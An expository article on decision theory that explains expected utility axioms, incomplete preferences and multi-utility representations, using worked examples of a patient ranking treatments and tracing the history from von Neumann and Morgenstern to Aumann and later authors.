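# Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences when the independence axiom fails

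## Preferences over lotteries and their representation by several utility functions

Decision theory studies how an agent ranks options whose outcomes are uncertain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its standard model in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They proposed a short list of axioms about how an agent ranks risky options. An agent that satisfies all of them behaves as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and ranked each option by its average utility, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes.

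One axiom on the list, completeness, requires the agent to rank every pair of options. People leave some pairs unranked, and committees do so even more often. A single utility function cannot describe such preferences, because it gives each option a number and any two numbers can be ranked. A set of utility functions can describe them if one option counts as at least as good as another when every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. If two functions rank the options in opposite orders, the pair stays unranked. Economists call such a set a multi-utility representation. The usual way of building one relies on independence, another axiom on the list that people violate, so agents who violate both axioms are harder to represent.

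### Outcomes, lotteries and the triangle

A treatment might leave a patient as ill as she is (w, the worst outcome), bring a partial recovery (m), or bring a full recovery (b, the best). A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, so here it is three probabilities that add up to one. A drug that always brings a partial recovery is the lottery that gives m for certain. An operation that cures four patients in five and does nothing for the fifth is the lottery with probability 0.8 on b and 0.2 on w.

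For two lotteries p and r and a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. If the hospital tosses a fair coin to decide between the operation and the drug, the patient faces the mixture with α = 0.5, which gives b with probability 0.4, w with probability 0.1 and m with probability 0.5. This notation assumes that the two-stage gamble, coin first and surgery second, is the same as the one-stage lottery with those final probabilities.

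Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a right-angled triangle, with m at the right angle, w at the far end of the horizontal side and b at the top of the vertical side. A point's horizontal distance from the vertical side is the probability of w, its height is the probability of b, and the remaining probability is that of m. Operations with no chance of a partial recovery lie on the sloping side between w and b. The mixtures of two lotteries form the straight segment between their points. Moving up replaces some chance of m with a chance of b, which is good for the patient, and moving right replaces it with a chance of w, which is bad. The hard comparisons are between two lotteries where one lies above and to the right of the other.

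### The axioms

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, groups the axioms into order, continuity and independence, where order means completeness and transitivity. Completeness implies reflexivity, because it also applies when a lottery is compared with itself, but anyone who drops completeness has to state reflexivity separately. Counting reflexivity separately gives five conditions: reflexivity, completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

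- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself. The drug is at least as good as the drug.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. A patient who ranks the 80 per cent operation above the drug, and the drug above a 20 per cent operation, ranks the first operation above the second.
- Completeness: for any p and q, either p is at least as good as q, or q is at least as good as p, or both. Between the drug and an operation with even odds, the patient puts one above the other or calls them equally good.
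- Continuity: if p stays at least as good as q while the probabilities in both move gradually towards a limit, the same holds at the limit. If the operation is at least as good as the drug at every success rate above 70 per cent, it is so at exactly 70.
- Independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r, for every r and every α above 0 and below 1. A patient who prefers the operation to the drug also prefers "operation on heads, no treatment on tails" to "drug on heads, no treatment on tails".

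A relation that is reflexive and transitive is a preorder, whether or not it is complete.

The standard argument for transitivity, repeated in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, is the money pump. An agent whose preferences run in a circle will accept a series of trades, each attractive in itself, and end up worse off than it began. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. A patient violates it if she prefers a drug to any operation with a risk of failure, however small, but prefers a certain cure to the drug, because her preference reverses only when the risk reaches zero. Theorists state continuity in several strengths. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) show in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that, for a preorder that satisfies independence, the main versions are equivalent when there are finitely many outcomes but can differ when the space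 of lotteries is very large.

Independence needs more of a defence. In the coin toss example, the patient gets no treatment on tails under either plan, and on heads she faces her original choice, so the tails branch gives her no reason to change her mind. This reasoning depends on the mixture being one of chances. McCarthy and colleagues point out that few people would satisfy the axiom if the points of the triangle stood for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. The ingredients of a drink are combined, whereas only one branch of a lottery happens. Even for lotteries, independence is often the most controversial of the five axioms, chiefly because of the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate it.

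### Unranked or indifferent

An agent may prefer neither of two lotteries because it is indifferent, meaning it considers each at least as good as the other, or because it does not rank them, meaning it considers neither at least as good as the other. A patient asked once to compare two treatments would report no preference in either case. Slightly improving one treatment can distinguish the cases, because an indifferent patient will then prefer the improved treatment, while a patient who did not rank the two may still have no preference.

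*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a well-known example that the philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986. A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. A slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the improvement should have made the legal career the better one.

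Suppose that the agent is indifferent between x and y, and let x⁺ be a slightly better version of x. Since x is at least as good as y, x⁺ is better than y by transitivity. So if the agent does not prefer x⁺ to y, it was not indifferent between x and y. If it also preferred neither x nor y to the other, the pair is unranked. The patient who cannot decide between the drug and an operation with a 50 per cent chance of success, and still cannot decide when that chance rises to 55 per cent, has left the pair unranked.

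Indifference is transitive, so if x is exactly as good as y and y is exactly as good as z, then x is exactly as good as z. But being unranked is not transitive, since in Raz's case x is unranked against y, and y against x⁺, yet x⁺ is better than x. An analyst who writes "indifferent" wherever a person has no preference will therefore soon have contradictory records.

The test assumes transitivity, though. Someone who wants to keep completeness can accept all of Raz's judgments and give up transitivity instead. That has a serious drawback here, because even a set of utility functions cannot represent an intransitive ranking. Alternatively, the person may have a preference between the careers but not know what it is. This reply is harder to dismiss, but an analyst who has to work from the comparisons people actually make will find the same gaps whether the preference is missing or just unknown.

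Philosophers call such unranked pairs incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers also use the word in a weaker sense, for options that can be ranked but whose difference in value cannot be measured, as when oatmeal is clearly better than cereal for breakfast but nobody can say by how much.

### Early doubts about completeness

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, in the 1953 edition of their book, called it "very dubious" whether an idealisation that treats completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel utility theory without that assumption. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real people, but he found completeness "hard to accept" even as a standard for rational agents. A patient who cannot rank a certain partial recovery against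 an even chance of a full one has made no obvious mistake.

The fact that people have to choose is weak support for completeness, because they would have to pick something even if they had no preference. The patient will leave the hospital with one treatment or the other, so her choice alone proves little about which she preferred. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) cites work in the revealed-preference approach, which infers preferences from choices. That work connects incompleteness with status quo bias and the endowment effect, two names for people's attachment to what they already have. Someone who would keep whichever of two things she happens to hold may not have ranked them.

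Preferences can also be incomplete when no individual is hesitant. A government that ranks one policy above another only if everyone is at least as well off under it cannot rank two policies when switching between them would make some people better off and others worse off. Similarly, in another of Leonetti's examples, a car buyer who cares about price, fuel efficiency, safety and style cannot rank some pairs of cars until she decides how to trade these off.

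### Several functions in place of one

These cases suggest representing an incomplete ranking with a separate utility function for each person or criterion. One option then ranks above another only if no function assigns the second option a higher utility. According to McCarthy and colleagues, von Neumann and Morgenstern envisaged something similar, a utility with several components, but did not develop it. Truman Bewley gave perhaps the earliest explicit example in 1986, and Efe Ok introduced the general concept in 2002.

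A multi-utility representation of a preference is a set U of real-valued functions on lotteries such that p is at least as good as q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U. These functions can take any form. In an expected multi-utility representation, each u in U instead assigns utilities to outcomes, and p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U, where E_p[u] is the sum of p(z)u(z) over all outcomes z. If U contains only one function, this is standard expected utility theory.

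Suppose two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, represent the patient's preferences. Both assign 0 to w and 1 to b, but u₁ assigns 0.3 to the partial recovery and u₂ assigns it 0.7. A partial recovery is not much better than none under u₁, but it is most of what she hopes for under u₂. The values of four treatments follow.

| Treatment | Expectation of u₁ | Expectation of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Operation, 80% success | 0.8 | 0.8 |
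| Operation, 50% success | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug (m for certain) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Operation, 20% success | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Four treatments make six pairs, and the functions rank five of them the same way. They rank the drug and the operation at even odds in opposite orders, so that pair is unranked. Raising the operation's success rate to 55 per cent leaves the pair unranked, as the small-improvement test requires, because 0.55 still lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

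Two lines run outwards from the corner m of the triangle, a steep one with slope 7/3 and a shallow one with slope 3/7. According to the pair of functions together, lotteries on or above the steep line are better than the drug, and lotteries on or below the shallow line are worse. The patient does not rank the lotteries between the lines against the drug. For an agent with one utility function, the two lines would coincide and every lottery would be ranked against the drug.

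Adding a third function that gives the partial recovery 0.5 leaves the ranking unchanged, because it is the average of the other two and so agrees with them whenever they agree on a pair. We should therefore not treat the number of functions as a count of people inside the patient's head, or of tastes that she may turn out to have. Leonetti mentions the second reading, on which the agent is unsure of its future tastes or attitudes to risk.

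Preferences with an expected multi-utility representation must satisfy independence, so an agent who violates independence has no such representation. If p and q are each given weight α > 0 in a mixture with the same lottery r, the difference between their expected utilities, E_p[u] − E_q[u], is multiplied by α and keeps its sign. This holds for every function in the set, so unranked pairs stay unranked. For example, when the drug and the even-odds operation are each mixed equally with no treatment, the drug's expected utility is 0.15 under u₁ and 0.35 under u₂, while the operation's is 0.25 under both, so the two functions still disagree about which is better.

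Such an agent still has a representation of the unrestricted kind whenever its preference is a preorder, a result that *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. The converse is immediate, because "at least as large under every function" is a reflexive and transitive relation. So the existence of a multi-utility representation of this kind implies only that the agent's preference is a preorder.

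When an agent's preferences are incomplete and violate independence, a representing set may well exist, but it is unclear how anyone could find it from a limited number of comparisons. Even with three outcomes, the triangle contains infinitely many lotteries, and the patient will answer only so many questions. For expected utilities this is manageable, because once w is fixed at 0 and b at 1, the only unknown is the utility of the third outcome, which is 0.3 under u₁ and 0.7 under u₂. Questions about success rates can narrow down both numbers. Without independence, a function's value at each point of the triangle may have to be found separately, and a comparison between two lotteries need not settle any other comparison.

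## How one utility function is built from a few comparisons, 1944 to 1953

When a patient's preferences satisfy all five conditions, including completeness, a single utility function describes them, and an analyst can build it from the patient's answers to a few questions. The analyst replaces each lottery with an equally good lottery between the best and worst outcomes, then ranks these new lotteries by their chance of the best outcome.

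Suppose this patient faces four possible outcomes: no improvement (w), a partial recovery (m₁), a nearly complete recovery (m₂) and a full recovery (b). The benchmark lottery B(α) gives b with probability α and w otherwise, so it is an operation with success rate α. B(1) guarantees a full recovery, and B(0) guarantees no improvement.

### Calibrating the outcomes

The patient's preferences are complete and transitive, so she can order the four outcomes from worst, w, to best, b. Independence ensures that she ranks no lottery over these outcomes above b or below w. If she were indifferent between b and w, she would be indifferent between all the lotteries, and any constant function would represent her preferences. So suppose she prefers b to w.

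The analyst also needs to know that she always prefers a higher success rate, and this depends on independence. Denti (2015) proves it in two steps in the lecture notes *Expected Utility*. Take B(0.6) and B(0.55) as an example. First, B(0.6) is better than w, because it puts b in place of w with probability 0.6 and changes nothing else. Second, B(0.55) is the same lottery as an 11/12 chance of B(0.6) and a 1/12 chance of w, since 11/12 of 0.6 is 0.55. Replacing that w with B(0.6) gives B(0.6) for certain, which is an improvement by independence.

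Calibration means finding the success rate at which the operation is exactly as good as a given outcome. For m₁, one set contains every rate α at which B(α) is at least as good as m₁, and a second set contains every rate at which m₁ is at least as good as B(α). The first set contains 1 and the second contains 0, so neither is empty. By completeness, every rate belongs to at least one of the sets, and by continuity, each set includes its boundary points. Two nonempty sets that include their boundary points cannot cover the interval from 0 to 1 without sharing a rate, and at a shared rate the patient is indifferent between the operation and m₁. There is only one such rate, because she strictly prefers higher rates to lower ones. That rate is the utility of m₁, written u(m₁).

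Suppose the patient's answers give u(m₁) = 0.4 and u(m₂) = 0.7. The same rule gives u(w) = 0 and u(b) = 1 without any questions. The rule depends on completeness, because otherwise some rates might belong to neither collection and she might not be indifferent at any rate.

### Replacing outcomes by benchmark lotteries

Now a new drug comes along that brings m₁ or m₂ with equal probability. The patient has never compared it with anything, but her two calibrations already determine how good it is. Writing ~ for "exactly as good as":

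0.5 m₁ + 0.5 m₂ ~ 0.5 B(0.4) + 0.5 m₂

0.5 B(0.4) + 0.5 m₂ ~ 0.5 B(0.4) + 0.5 B(0.7)

0.5 B(0.4) + 0.5 B(0.7) = B(0.55)

Independence justifies the first two lines. The patient is indifferent between m₁ and B(0.4), so she is also indifferent between a lottery that gives m₁ or m₂ with equal probability and one that gives B(0.4) or m₂ with equal probability. The second line replaces m₂ with B(0.7) in the same way. The third line only requires calculating the total probability of b, which is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. By transitivity, the drug is exactly as good as B(0.55), so an operation with a 60 per cent success rate is better than the drug.

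The same replacements work for any lottery p. If p gives each outcome z with probability p(z), it is exactly as good as the benchmark lottery whose success rate is the sum of p(z)u(z) over all outcomes. That sum is the expected utility E_p[u]. This average appears because it is the total chance of b once every outcome is replaced by its benchmark lottery. The argument does not assume that the patient calculates averages or cares about them.

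Her two calibrations rank these four treatments, and would rank any others with the same possible outcomes.

| Treatment | w | m₁ | m₂ | b | Equally good benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | B(0.60) |
| Drug followed by surgery | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | B(0.57) |
| Injections | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | B(0.56) |
| New drug | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B(0.55) |

### Why n − 2 calibrations are enough

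With n outcomes, the analyst gives two of them the values 0 and 1 and calibrates the other n − 2. Ten outcomes therefore need eight calibrations, although there are infinitely many lotteries over them.

The triangle of lotteries over w, m and b shows why so few comparisons are enough. Suppose the patient calibrates m at 0.4. Then the corner m, the point B(0.4) on the sloping side, and every point on the segment between them are equally good. This segment has slope 2/3. Mixing both of its ends with the same lottery r shortens the segment and moves it towards r, but keeps its slope the same. By independence, the ends of the new segment are still equally good. Since r can be any lottery, every line of equally good lotteries in the triangle has slope 2/3, so this one calibration settles every comparison there.

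With four outcomes, the lotteries fill a pyramid instead of a triangle, and equally good lotteries form parallel planes. Two calibrations fix the tilt of the planes. Each further outcome adds one dimension and needs one more calibration. Without independence, the lines in the triangle could bend or change slope, and the analyst might have to calibrate every lottery separately.

### The axiom missing from the 1944 list

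Von Neumann and Morgenstern never listed independence among their axioms. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain how the 1944 argument could be correct without it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities were in effect classes of equally good lotteries, and they applied probabilities to these classes. A mixture of two classes only makes sense if it does not matter which member of each class goes into the mixture. So they had already assumed that replacing a lottery inside a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is a form of independence.

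Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with adding masses. The total weight of two objects on a scale stays the same if one is replaced by another of equal mass. Physicists have established this by experiment, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding condition for lotteries has no such support. Experiments on risky choice have repeatedly found that people violate it.

Norman Dalkey identified the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the independence axiom in the same issue of *Econometrica* in 1950. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the remaining confusion in 1952.

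Independence cannot be replaced by the weaker condition that a mixture never ranks above the better of its two parts or below the worse. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed in 1948 that this condition was enough, but Paul Samuelson convinced Savage in 1950 that they were mistaken. In the triangle, the weaker condition allows the straight lines of equally good lotteries to have different slopes, so calibrating m would fix only the line through m. Savage persuaded Samuelson that a rational agent should satisfy independence. Savage first used an argument about bets, but Samuelson came to prefer the argument that only one branch of a lottery ever happens.

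### Herstein and Milnor's mixture sets

In 1953 the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor published a version of the theorem that no longer required the options to be lotteries. According to Denti, they wanted to avoid assumptions about which lotteries count as close to one another. Their options only have to form a mixture set, in which any two options a and b and any number μ from 0 to 1 determine a further option μa + (1−μ)b. Qin and Shubik (2015), in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, give the three rules that this operation has to satisfy:

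- 1a + 0b = a. A mixture with all its weight on a is a itself.
- μa + (1−μ)b = (1−μ)b + μa. The order of the parts makes no difference.
- λ[μa + (1−μ)b] + (1−λ)b = λμa + (1−λμ)b, for every λ from 0 to 1. Adding b in two rounds gives the same result as adding it all at once.

The third rule is what made an 11/12 chance of B(0.6), with w otherwise, the same lottery as B(0.55).

Herstein and Milnor kept completeness and transitivity. They stated continuity using only the weights in a mixture. For any x, y and z, the set of weights α at which αx + (1−α)y is at least as good as z is closed, and so is the set at which z is at least as good as the mixture. Their independence axiom requires only that if x and z are equally good, then so are the even mixtures 0.5x + 0.5y and 0.5z + 0.5y, for every y.

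Repeating the halving extends this to other weights. Mixing both sides with y again gives the result for a weight of one quarter on x and z, and mixing one side with x and the other with z gives it for three quarters. Further rounds give eighths and sixteenths, but no number of rounds gives one third, so the proof needs continuity to cover the remaining weights. Denti warns that this proof is much harder than the one from the usual independence axiom. Both proofs show that the preference is represented by a linear function U, meaning that U(αx + (1−α)y) = αU(x) + (1−α)U(y). On lotteries over finitely many outcomes, a linear function is exactly an expected utility.

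The theorem also covers sets of options with no best or worst member, such as lotteries over unlimited sums of money. In that case, the analyst picks any two reference options, b and w, with b better than w, and gives them the values 1 and 0 as before. For an option x that is better than b, she finds the α at which b is exactly as good as αx + (1−α)w. Linearity gives 1 = αU(x), so U(x) = 1/α. For example, if b is as good as an even chance of x or w, then x has utility 2. A similar calculation gives negative values to options below w. Denti shows that the values found within different ranges of options agree wherever the ranges overlap, so they form one function.

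This generality does not make the axioms more believable. Blends of coffee, milk and sugar, for example, form a mixture set, but McCarthy and colleagues doubted that independence holds for them. The theorem also requires the set to contain every mixture of any two options. O'Callaghan (2018), in *Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets*, extends it to sets where some mixtures are missing, and finds that this requires stronger axioms.

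### Scale and origin

The analyst chose the values 0 for w and 1 for b, but any two numbers would work as long as b gets the higher one. Multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant changes the expected utility of every lottery in the same way, so the ranking stays the same.

These are the only changes possible. Let v be any other utility on outcomes whose expectation represents the same preferences. Since m₁ is exactly as good as B(0.4), v(m₁) must equal 0.4 v(b) + 0.6 v(w). The same reasoning applies to every outcome x:

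v(x) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)] u(x)

The values of v(w) and v(b) determine every other value of v. For example, if v(w) = 10 and v(b) = 60, then v(m₁) = 30 and v(m₂) = 45. Utility scales that start from different values of v(w) and v(b) are related in the same way as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The ratio of two utilities therefore has no meaning, since the utility of m₂ is 1.75 times that of m₁ on the first scale (0.7 against 0.4) but 1.5 times on the second. Differences can be compared, however. The step from w to m₁ is larger than the step from m₁ to m₂ on both scales, which is equivalent to preferring m₁ to an even chance of w or m₂.

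Choices between lotteries do not show whether the patient would also feel that the first step is the greater improvement. In 1975 Lloyd Shapley showed how to build a utility scale from direct judgments about which improvement is greater, without using lotteries. Qin and Shubik claim to prove that his scale must agree with the lottery scale if the judgments are about levels of lottery utility and satisfy Shapley's axioms. Their proof has a gap, because it treats every function that ranks the options in the same order as u as a rescaling of u. Squaring the expected utility of each lottery keeps the order, but the result is not linear, so it is not a rescaling of u. A person who judges improvements by differences in squared utility satisfies Shapley's axioms but disagrees with the lottery scale. Qin and Shubik suspect that the two scales will not match in practice.

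### From proof to questionnaire

In the 1960s Howard Raiffa, Ward Edwards and others developed decision analysis, a set of methods for helping people with complicated choices. Its central idea, according to Abdellaoui and Gonzales in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (2013), is to elicit a person's utility function in a simple setting and then use it to score every action the person could take. Recording the person's preference between every pair of options instead is often impractical, because there are far too many pairs to ask about or store.

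To calibrate m₁, an analyst can ask whether the patient would rather have m₁ or an operation with a 50 per cent chance of success. If she chooses the operation, the analyst next asks about a success rate of 25 per cent, and if she chooses m₁, the analyst asks about 75 per cent. Each answer halves the range of possible values for u(m₁), so seven answers locate it to within one percentage point, and fourteen are enough for both m₁ and m₂.

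Even n − 2 calibrations can be too many when outcomes differ in several respects. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give the example of a computer buyer who cares about brand, processor, storage, screen, memory and price. With five possibilities for each, there are 15,625 computers and 15,623 calibrations. Analysts therefore look for buyers whose utility is a sum of six functions, one for each feature. Setting the worst level of each feature to 0 leaves 24 numbers. Setting the best computer's total to 1 determines one of these from the others, so 23 calibrations are enough. This shortcut requires a condition on how the features combine, in addition to independence. Fishburn and Wakker stress that decision analysis based on expected utility is only as justified as independence.

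People also find it hard to give exact answers. A patient might say she is indifferent between any two operations whose success rates differ by less than one percentage point. If she were truly indifferent, transitivity would make her indifferent between B(0) and B(1), through a long series of small steps. Denti makes the same argument about sums of money. The analyst should take the patient's answer to mean that she cannot tell the two operations apart.

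A wrong calibration affects every lottery that contains the outcome. Suppose the analyst records u(m₁) as 0.5 when the correct value is 0.4. The drug that brings m₁ or m₂ with equal probability then appears as good as B(0.6) instead of B(0.55). The analyst would therefore recommend the drug over an operation with a 58 per cent success rate, although the patient prefers the operation. In general, the error in a lottery's expected utility is the error in u(m₁) times the probability of m₁, so it cancels out in a comparison of two lotteries that give m₁ the same probability. If several calibrations are wrong, the error in a lottery's expected utility is the average of their errors weighted by the outcomes' probabilities, so it is never larger than the worst single error.

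Errors can also spread from one calibration to the next. An analyst might calibrate m₂ against m₁ and b instead of w and b, and find that m₂ is exactly as good as an even chance of m₁ or b. If u(m₁) is 0.4, then u(m₂) is 0.7, but an analyst who has recorded u(m₁) as 0.5 will calculate u(m₂) as 0.75.

To check the patient's answers, the analyst can ask her one more question: which success rate would make the operation exactly as good as the new drug? If she says 0.55, her answers are consistent. If she says 0.48, either she made a mistake in one of her answers or her preferences violate independence. Repeating the questions helps to tell which, because a careless answer will probably change, while a violation of independence will tend to recur.

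## How a set of utility functions is built when only completeness is dropped, 1962 to 2022

Suppose another patient faces the same four outcomes, w, m₁, m₂ and b, and satisfies every condition except completeness. An analyst tries to calibrate m₁ by offering her operations with different success rates. She finds the operation at least as good as m₁ when the rate is 60 per cent or more, and m₁ at least as good as the operation when the rate is 30 per cent or less. Between those rates, she does not rank the two. No operation is exactly as good as m₁, so the analyst has no benchmark lottery to substitute for it and cannot complete the first step of the calibration.

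If independence holds, the analyst can still construct a set of utility functions, rather than a single number for each outcome. The analyst collects the changes in probability that the patient considers improvements, then finds every utility function for which these changes raise expected utility.

### Only the direction matters

The difference p − q shows how the probability of each outcome changes when the patient gives up q for p. With the outcomes in the order w, m₁, m₂, b, B(0.6) − m₁ is (0.4, −1, 0, 0.6). The entries add up to zero because the total probability stays at one.

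Under independence, the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the direction of their difference. Suppose that p − q = λ(p′ − q′) for some λ > 0. Then p is at least as good as q exactly when p′ is at least as good as q′. To prove this, rearrange the equation as p + λq′ = q + λp′ and divide by 1 + λ, so that both sides become lotteries:

(p + λq′)/(1 + λ) = (q + λp′)/(1 + λ)

Suppose that p′ is at least as good as q′. Mixing each of them with q in the same proportions preserves the ranking, so (q + λp′)/(1 + λ) is at least as good as (q + λq′)/(1 + λ). By the equation above, the first mixture equals (p + λq′)/(1 + λ). Both mixtures therefore contain q′ with the same weight, and independence lets us cancel it, so p is at least as good as q. The converse follows by exchanging the two pairs and replacing λ with 1/λ.

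For example, one treatment has probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.3) and another has (0.2, 0.8, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.2, −0.5, 0, 0.3), which is half of B(0.6) − m₁. The patient finds B(0.6) at least as good as m₁, so the first treatment is at least as good as the second, even if she has never thought about either.

As in the earlier example with two utility functions, her two answers about m₁ give two lines through the corner m₁ of the triangle for w, m₁ and b. These lines have slopes 3/2 and 3/7. Because only directions matter, parallel lines through any other point determine the comparisons there. The upper contour set of a lottery, meaning all the lotteries at least as good as it, is therefore the same wedge everywhere, except where the sides of the triangle cut it off.

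### From a list of comparisons to a cone

The cone of preferred directions contains every positive multiple of a difference p − q where p is at least as good as q. By the result just proved, the patient finds p at least as good as q exactly when p − q is in the cone. McCarthy and colleagues credit Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells with this correspondence between preferences and cones.

Reflexivity puts the zero direction in the cone. Transitivity makes the cone convex, so the sum of two preferred directions is also preferred. Suppose a lottery s gives every outcome positive probability. A small step from s in the first direction, followed by a small step in the second, leads each time to a lottery at least as good as the one before, so the final lottery is at least as good as s. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its boundary.

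A short list of comparisons can determine the whole cone. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calls a list a basis if every other ranking follows from it by the axioms. If the list is finite, with differences d₁ to dₖ, the cone consists of all the sums c₁d₁ + … + cₖdₖ in which no coefficient is negative. Suppose that these four comparisons are a basis for the patient's preferences:

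- B(0.6) is at least as good as m₁.
- m₁ is at least as good as B(0.3).
- b is at least as good as m₂.
- m₂ is at least as good as the even mixture of m₁ and b.

The list need not include b against w, because the first two differences add up to B(0.6) − B(0.3), which is 0.3(b − w).

The list also contains no comparison of m₂ with an operation, but it implies one:

m₂ − B(0.65) = [m₂ − (0.5m₁ + 0.5b)] + 0.5[m₁ − B(0.3)]

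The right-hand side is the fourth difference plus half the second, so m₂ is at least as good as an operation with a 65 per cent success rate. The patient could also reach this conclusion by replacing m₁ with B(0.3) in the even mixture of m₁ and b. This gives B(0.65), which is no better than the original mixture, and that mixture is no better than m₂.

### From the cone to the utilities

Utility functions provide a test of whether a given direction is a sum of listed ones, which can be hard to see directly. If the patient finds p at least as good as q, a utility function u respects that comparison when E_p[u] is at least E_q[u]. Each listed comparison therefore gives one linear inequality in the utilities of the outcomes, and the functions that satisfy all these inequalities form the dual cone.

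If p − q is a sum of listed differences with nonnegative coefficients, every function in the dual cone gives p at least as high a value as q, because it gives each term a value of at least zero. Farkas's lemma supplies the converse, that if p − q is not such a sum, some function in the dual cone gives p a strictly lower value than q. This is because a flat surface through the origin can separate a closed convex cone from any point outside it, and the coefficients of that surface are the utilities. A patient with that single utility function would satisfy all the axioms and agree with the whole list, yet rank q above p, so the list cannot imply that p is at least as good as q.

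The bipolar theorem extends this to closed convex cones that no finite list generates. In the form Leonetti uses, taking the dual of such a cone twice gives back the original cone. An analyst can therefore derive utilities from preferences and recover the same preferences from those utilities.

For this patient, set u(w) = 0 and u(b) = 1. The four comparisons become:

- u(m₁) ≤ 0.6
- u(m₁) ≥ 0.3
- u(m₂) ≤ 1
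- u(m₂) ≥ (u(m₁) + 1)/2

The last two place u(m₂) between (u(m₁) + 1)/2 and 1. Since u(m₁) is at least 0.3, u(m₂) is at least 0.65, which again makes m₂ at least as good as B(0.65).

The permitted utilities fill a four-sided region when u(m₁) is plotted against u(m₂). The corners of this region are enough to represent the preference, because the difference between two expected utilities is linear in u(m₁) and u(m₂) and is therefore lowest at a corner. The table gives the expected utilities of the four treatments that the patient with complete preferences ranked. Each column is headed by its values of u(m₁) and u(m₂).

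| Treatment | 0.3 and 0.65 | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, 60% success | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Drug followed by surgery | 0.515 | 0.680 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Injections | 0.520 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| New drug | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.650 |

The first two columns alone put every pair in opposite orders, so this patient ranks none of the six pairs. The patient still considers the new drug at least as good as an operation with a 47.5 per cent success rate, and an operation with an 80 per cent success rate at least as good as the new drug. In Nau's terms, these success rates are the lower and upper bounds on the drug's expected utility.

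The construction also reveals contradictions. Suppose the patient adds that an operation with a 60 per cent success rate, B(0.6), is at least as good as m₂. Since m₂ is at least as good as B(0.65), B(0.6) would then be at least as good as B(0.65), and having no improvement would be at least as good as making a full recovery. No utility function that puts b above w is consistent with all five answers, so the patient has to withdraw one of them.

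No fixed number of questions is always enough. With three outcomes, the possible utilities of the middle one form an interval, which two numbers describe. With four outcomes, the possible utilities of the middle two form a region of the plane, and if that region has a curved edge, no finite list of comparisons generates the cone. An analyst who stops early will still draw only correct conclusions from correct answers, but cannot tell whether the remaining pairs are unranked or just not yet asked about.

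### Why a range for each outcome is not enough

The patient's preferences imply that u(m₁) lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and u(m₂) between 0.65 and 1, but these ranges omit a link between the two utilities. She said that m₂ was at least as good as the even mixture of m₁ and b. The ranges still permit u(m₁) = 0.6 with u(m₂) = 0.65, which gives the mixture an expected utility of 0.8, higher than that of m₂. The ranges alone therefore leave m₂ and the mixture unranked.

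Assigning a range of utilities to each whole lottery works no better. Suppose the analyst ranks one lottery above another exactly when its entire range lies higher. Then m₂, with a range from 0.65 to 1, ranks above m₁, with a range from 0.3 to 0.6. By independence, a lottery that gives m₂ with probability 0.2 and m₁ otherwise should also rank above m₁. But its range starts at 0.37, inside the range of m₁, so the two are unranked. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) notes a similar failure in the utility-interval representation that Manzini and Mariotti proposed in 2008. Even if p ranks above q in that representation, p mixed with enough of a third lottery typically doesn't rank above q mixed in the same way.

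### Aumann's one-way utility

The first theorems without completeness used a single utility function. In 1962, Aumann looked for a function u such that E_p[u] > E_q[u] whenever p is strictly better than q, and E_p[u] = E_q[u] whenever p and q are equally good. Neither condition works in reverse, so a higher expected utility does not imply a preference.

Such a function is useful for choosing, because no available lottery is better than one with the highest expected utility. For the patient, one suitable function has u(m₁) = 0.45 and u(m₂) = 0.9, and it ranks the injections first among the four treatments. Another, with u(m₁) = 0.58 and u(m₂) = 0.82, ranks the new drug first. She has no reason to object to either choice. But an analyst who knew only one of the functions would wrongly conclude that she ranked all four treatments. As Evren puts it, such a function extends the preference to a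 complete one but does not characterise the original preference.

Aumann also assumed less continuity than later authors. According to McCarthy and colleagues, he considered the condition that Herstein and Milnor used too strong for his purposes. If every mixture of x and y that contains some x is better than z, his condition requires only that z not be better than y, while the stronger condition requires y to be at least as good as z. In his 1964 correction, Aumann reported that his condition was too weak for one of his theorems, Theorem B, which was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under either of two stronger continuity conditions. Aumann published a further corrigendum in 2019.

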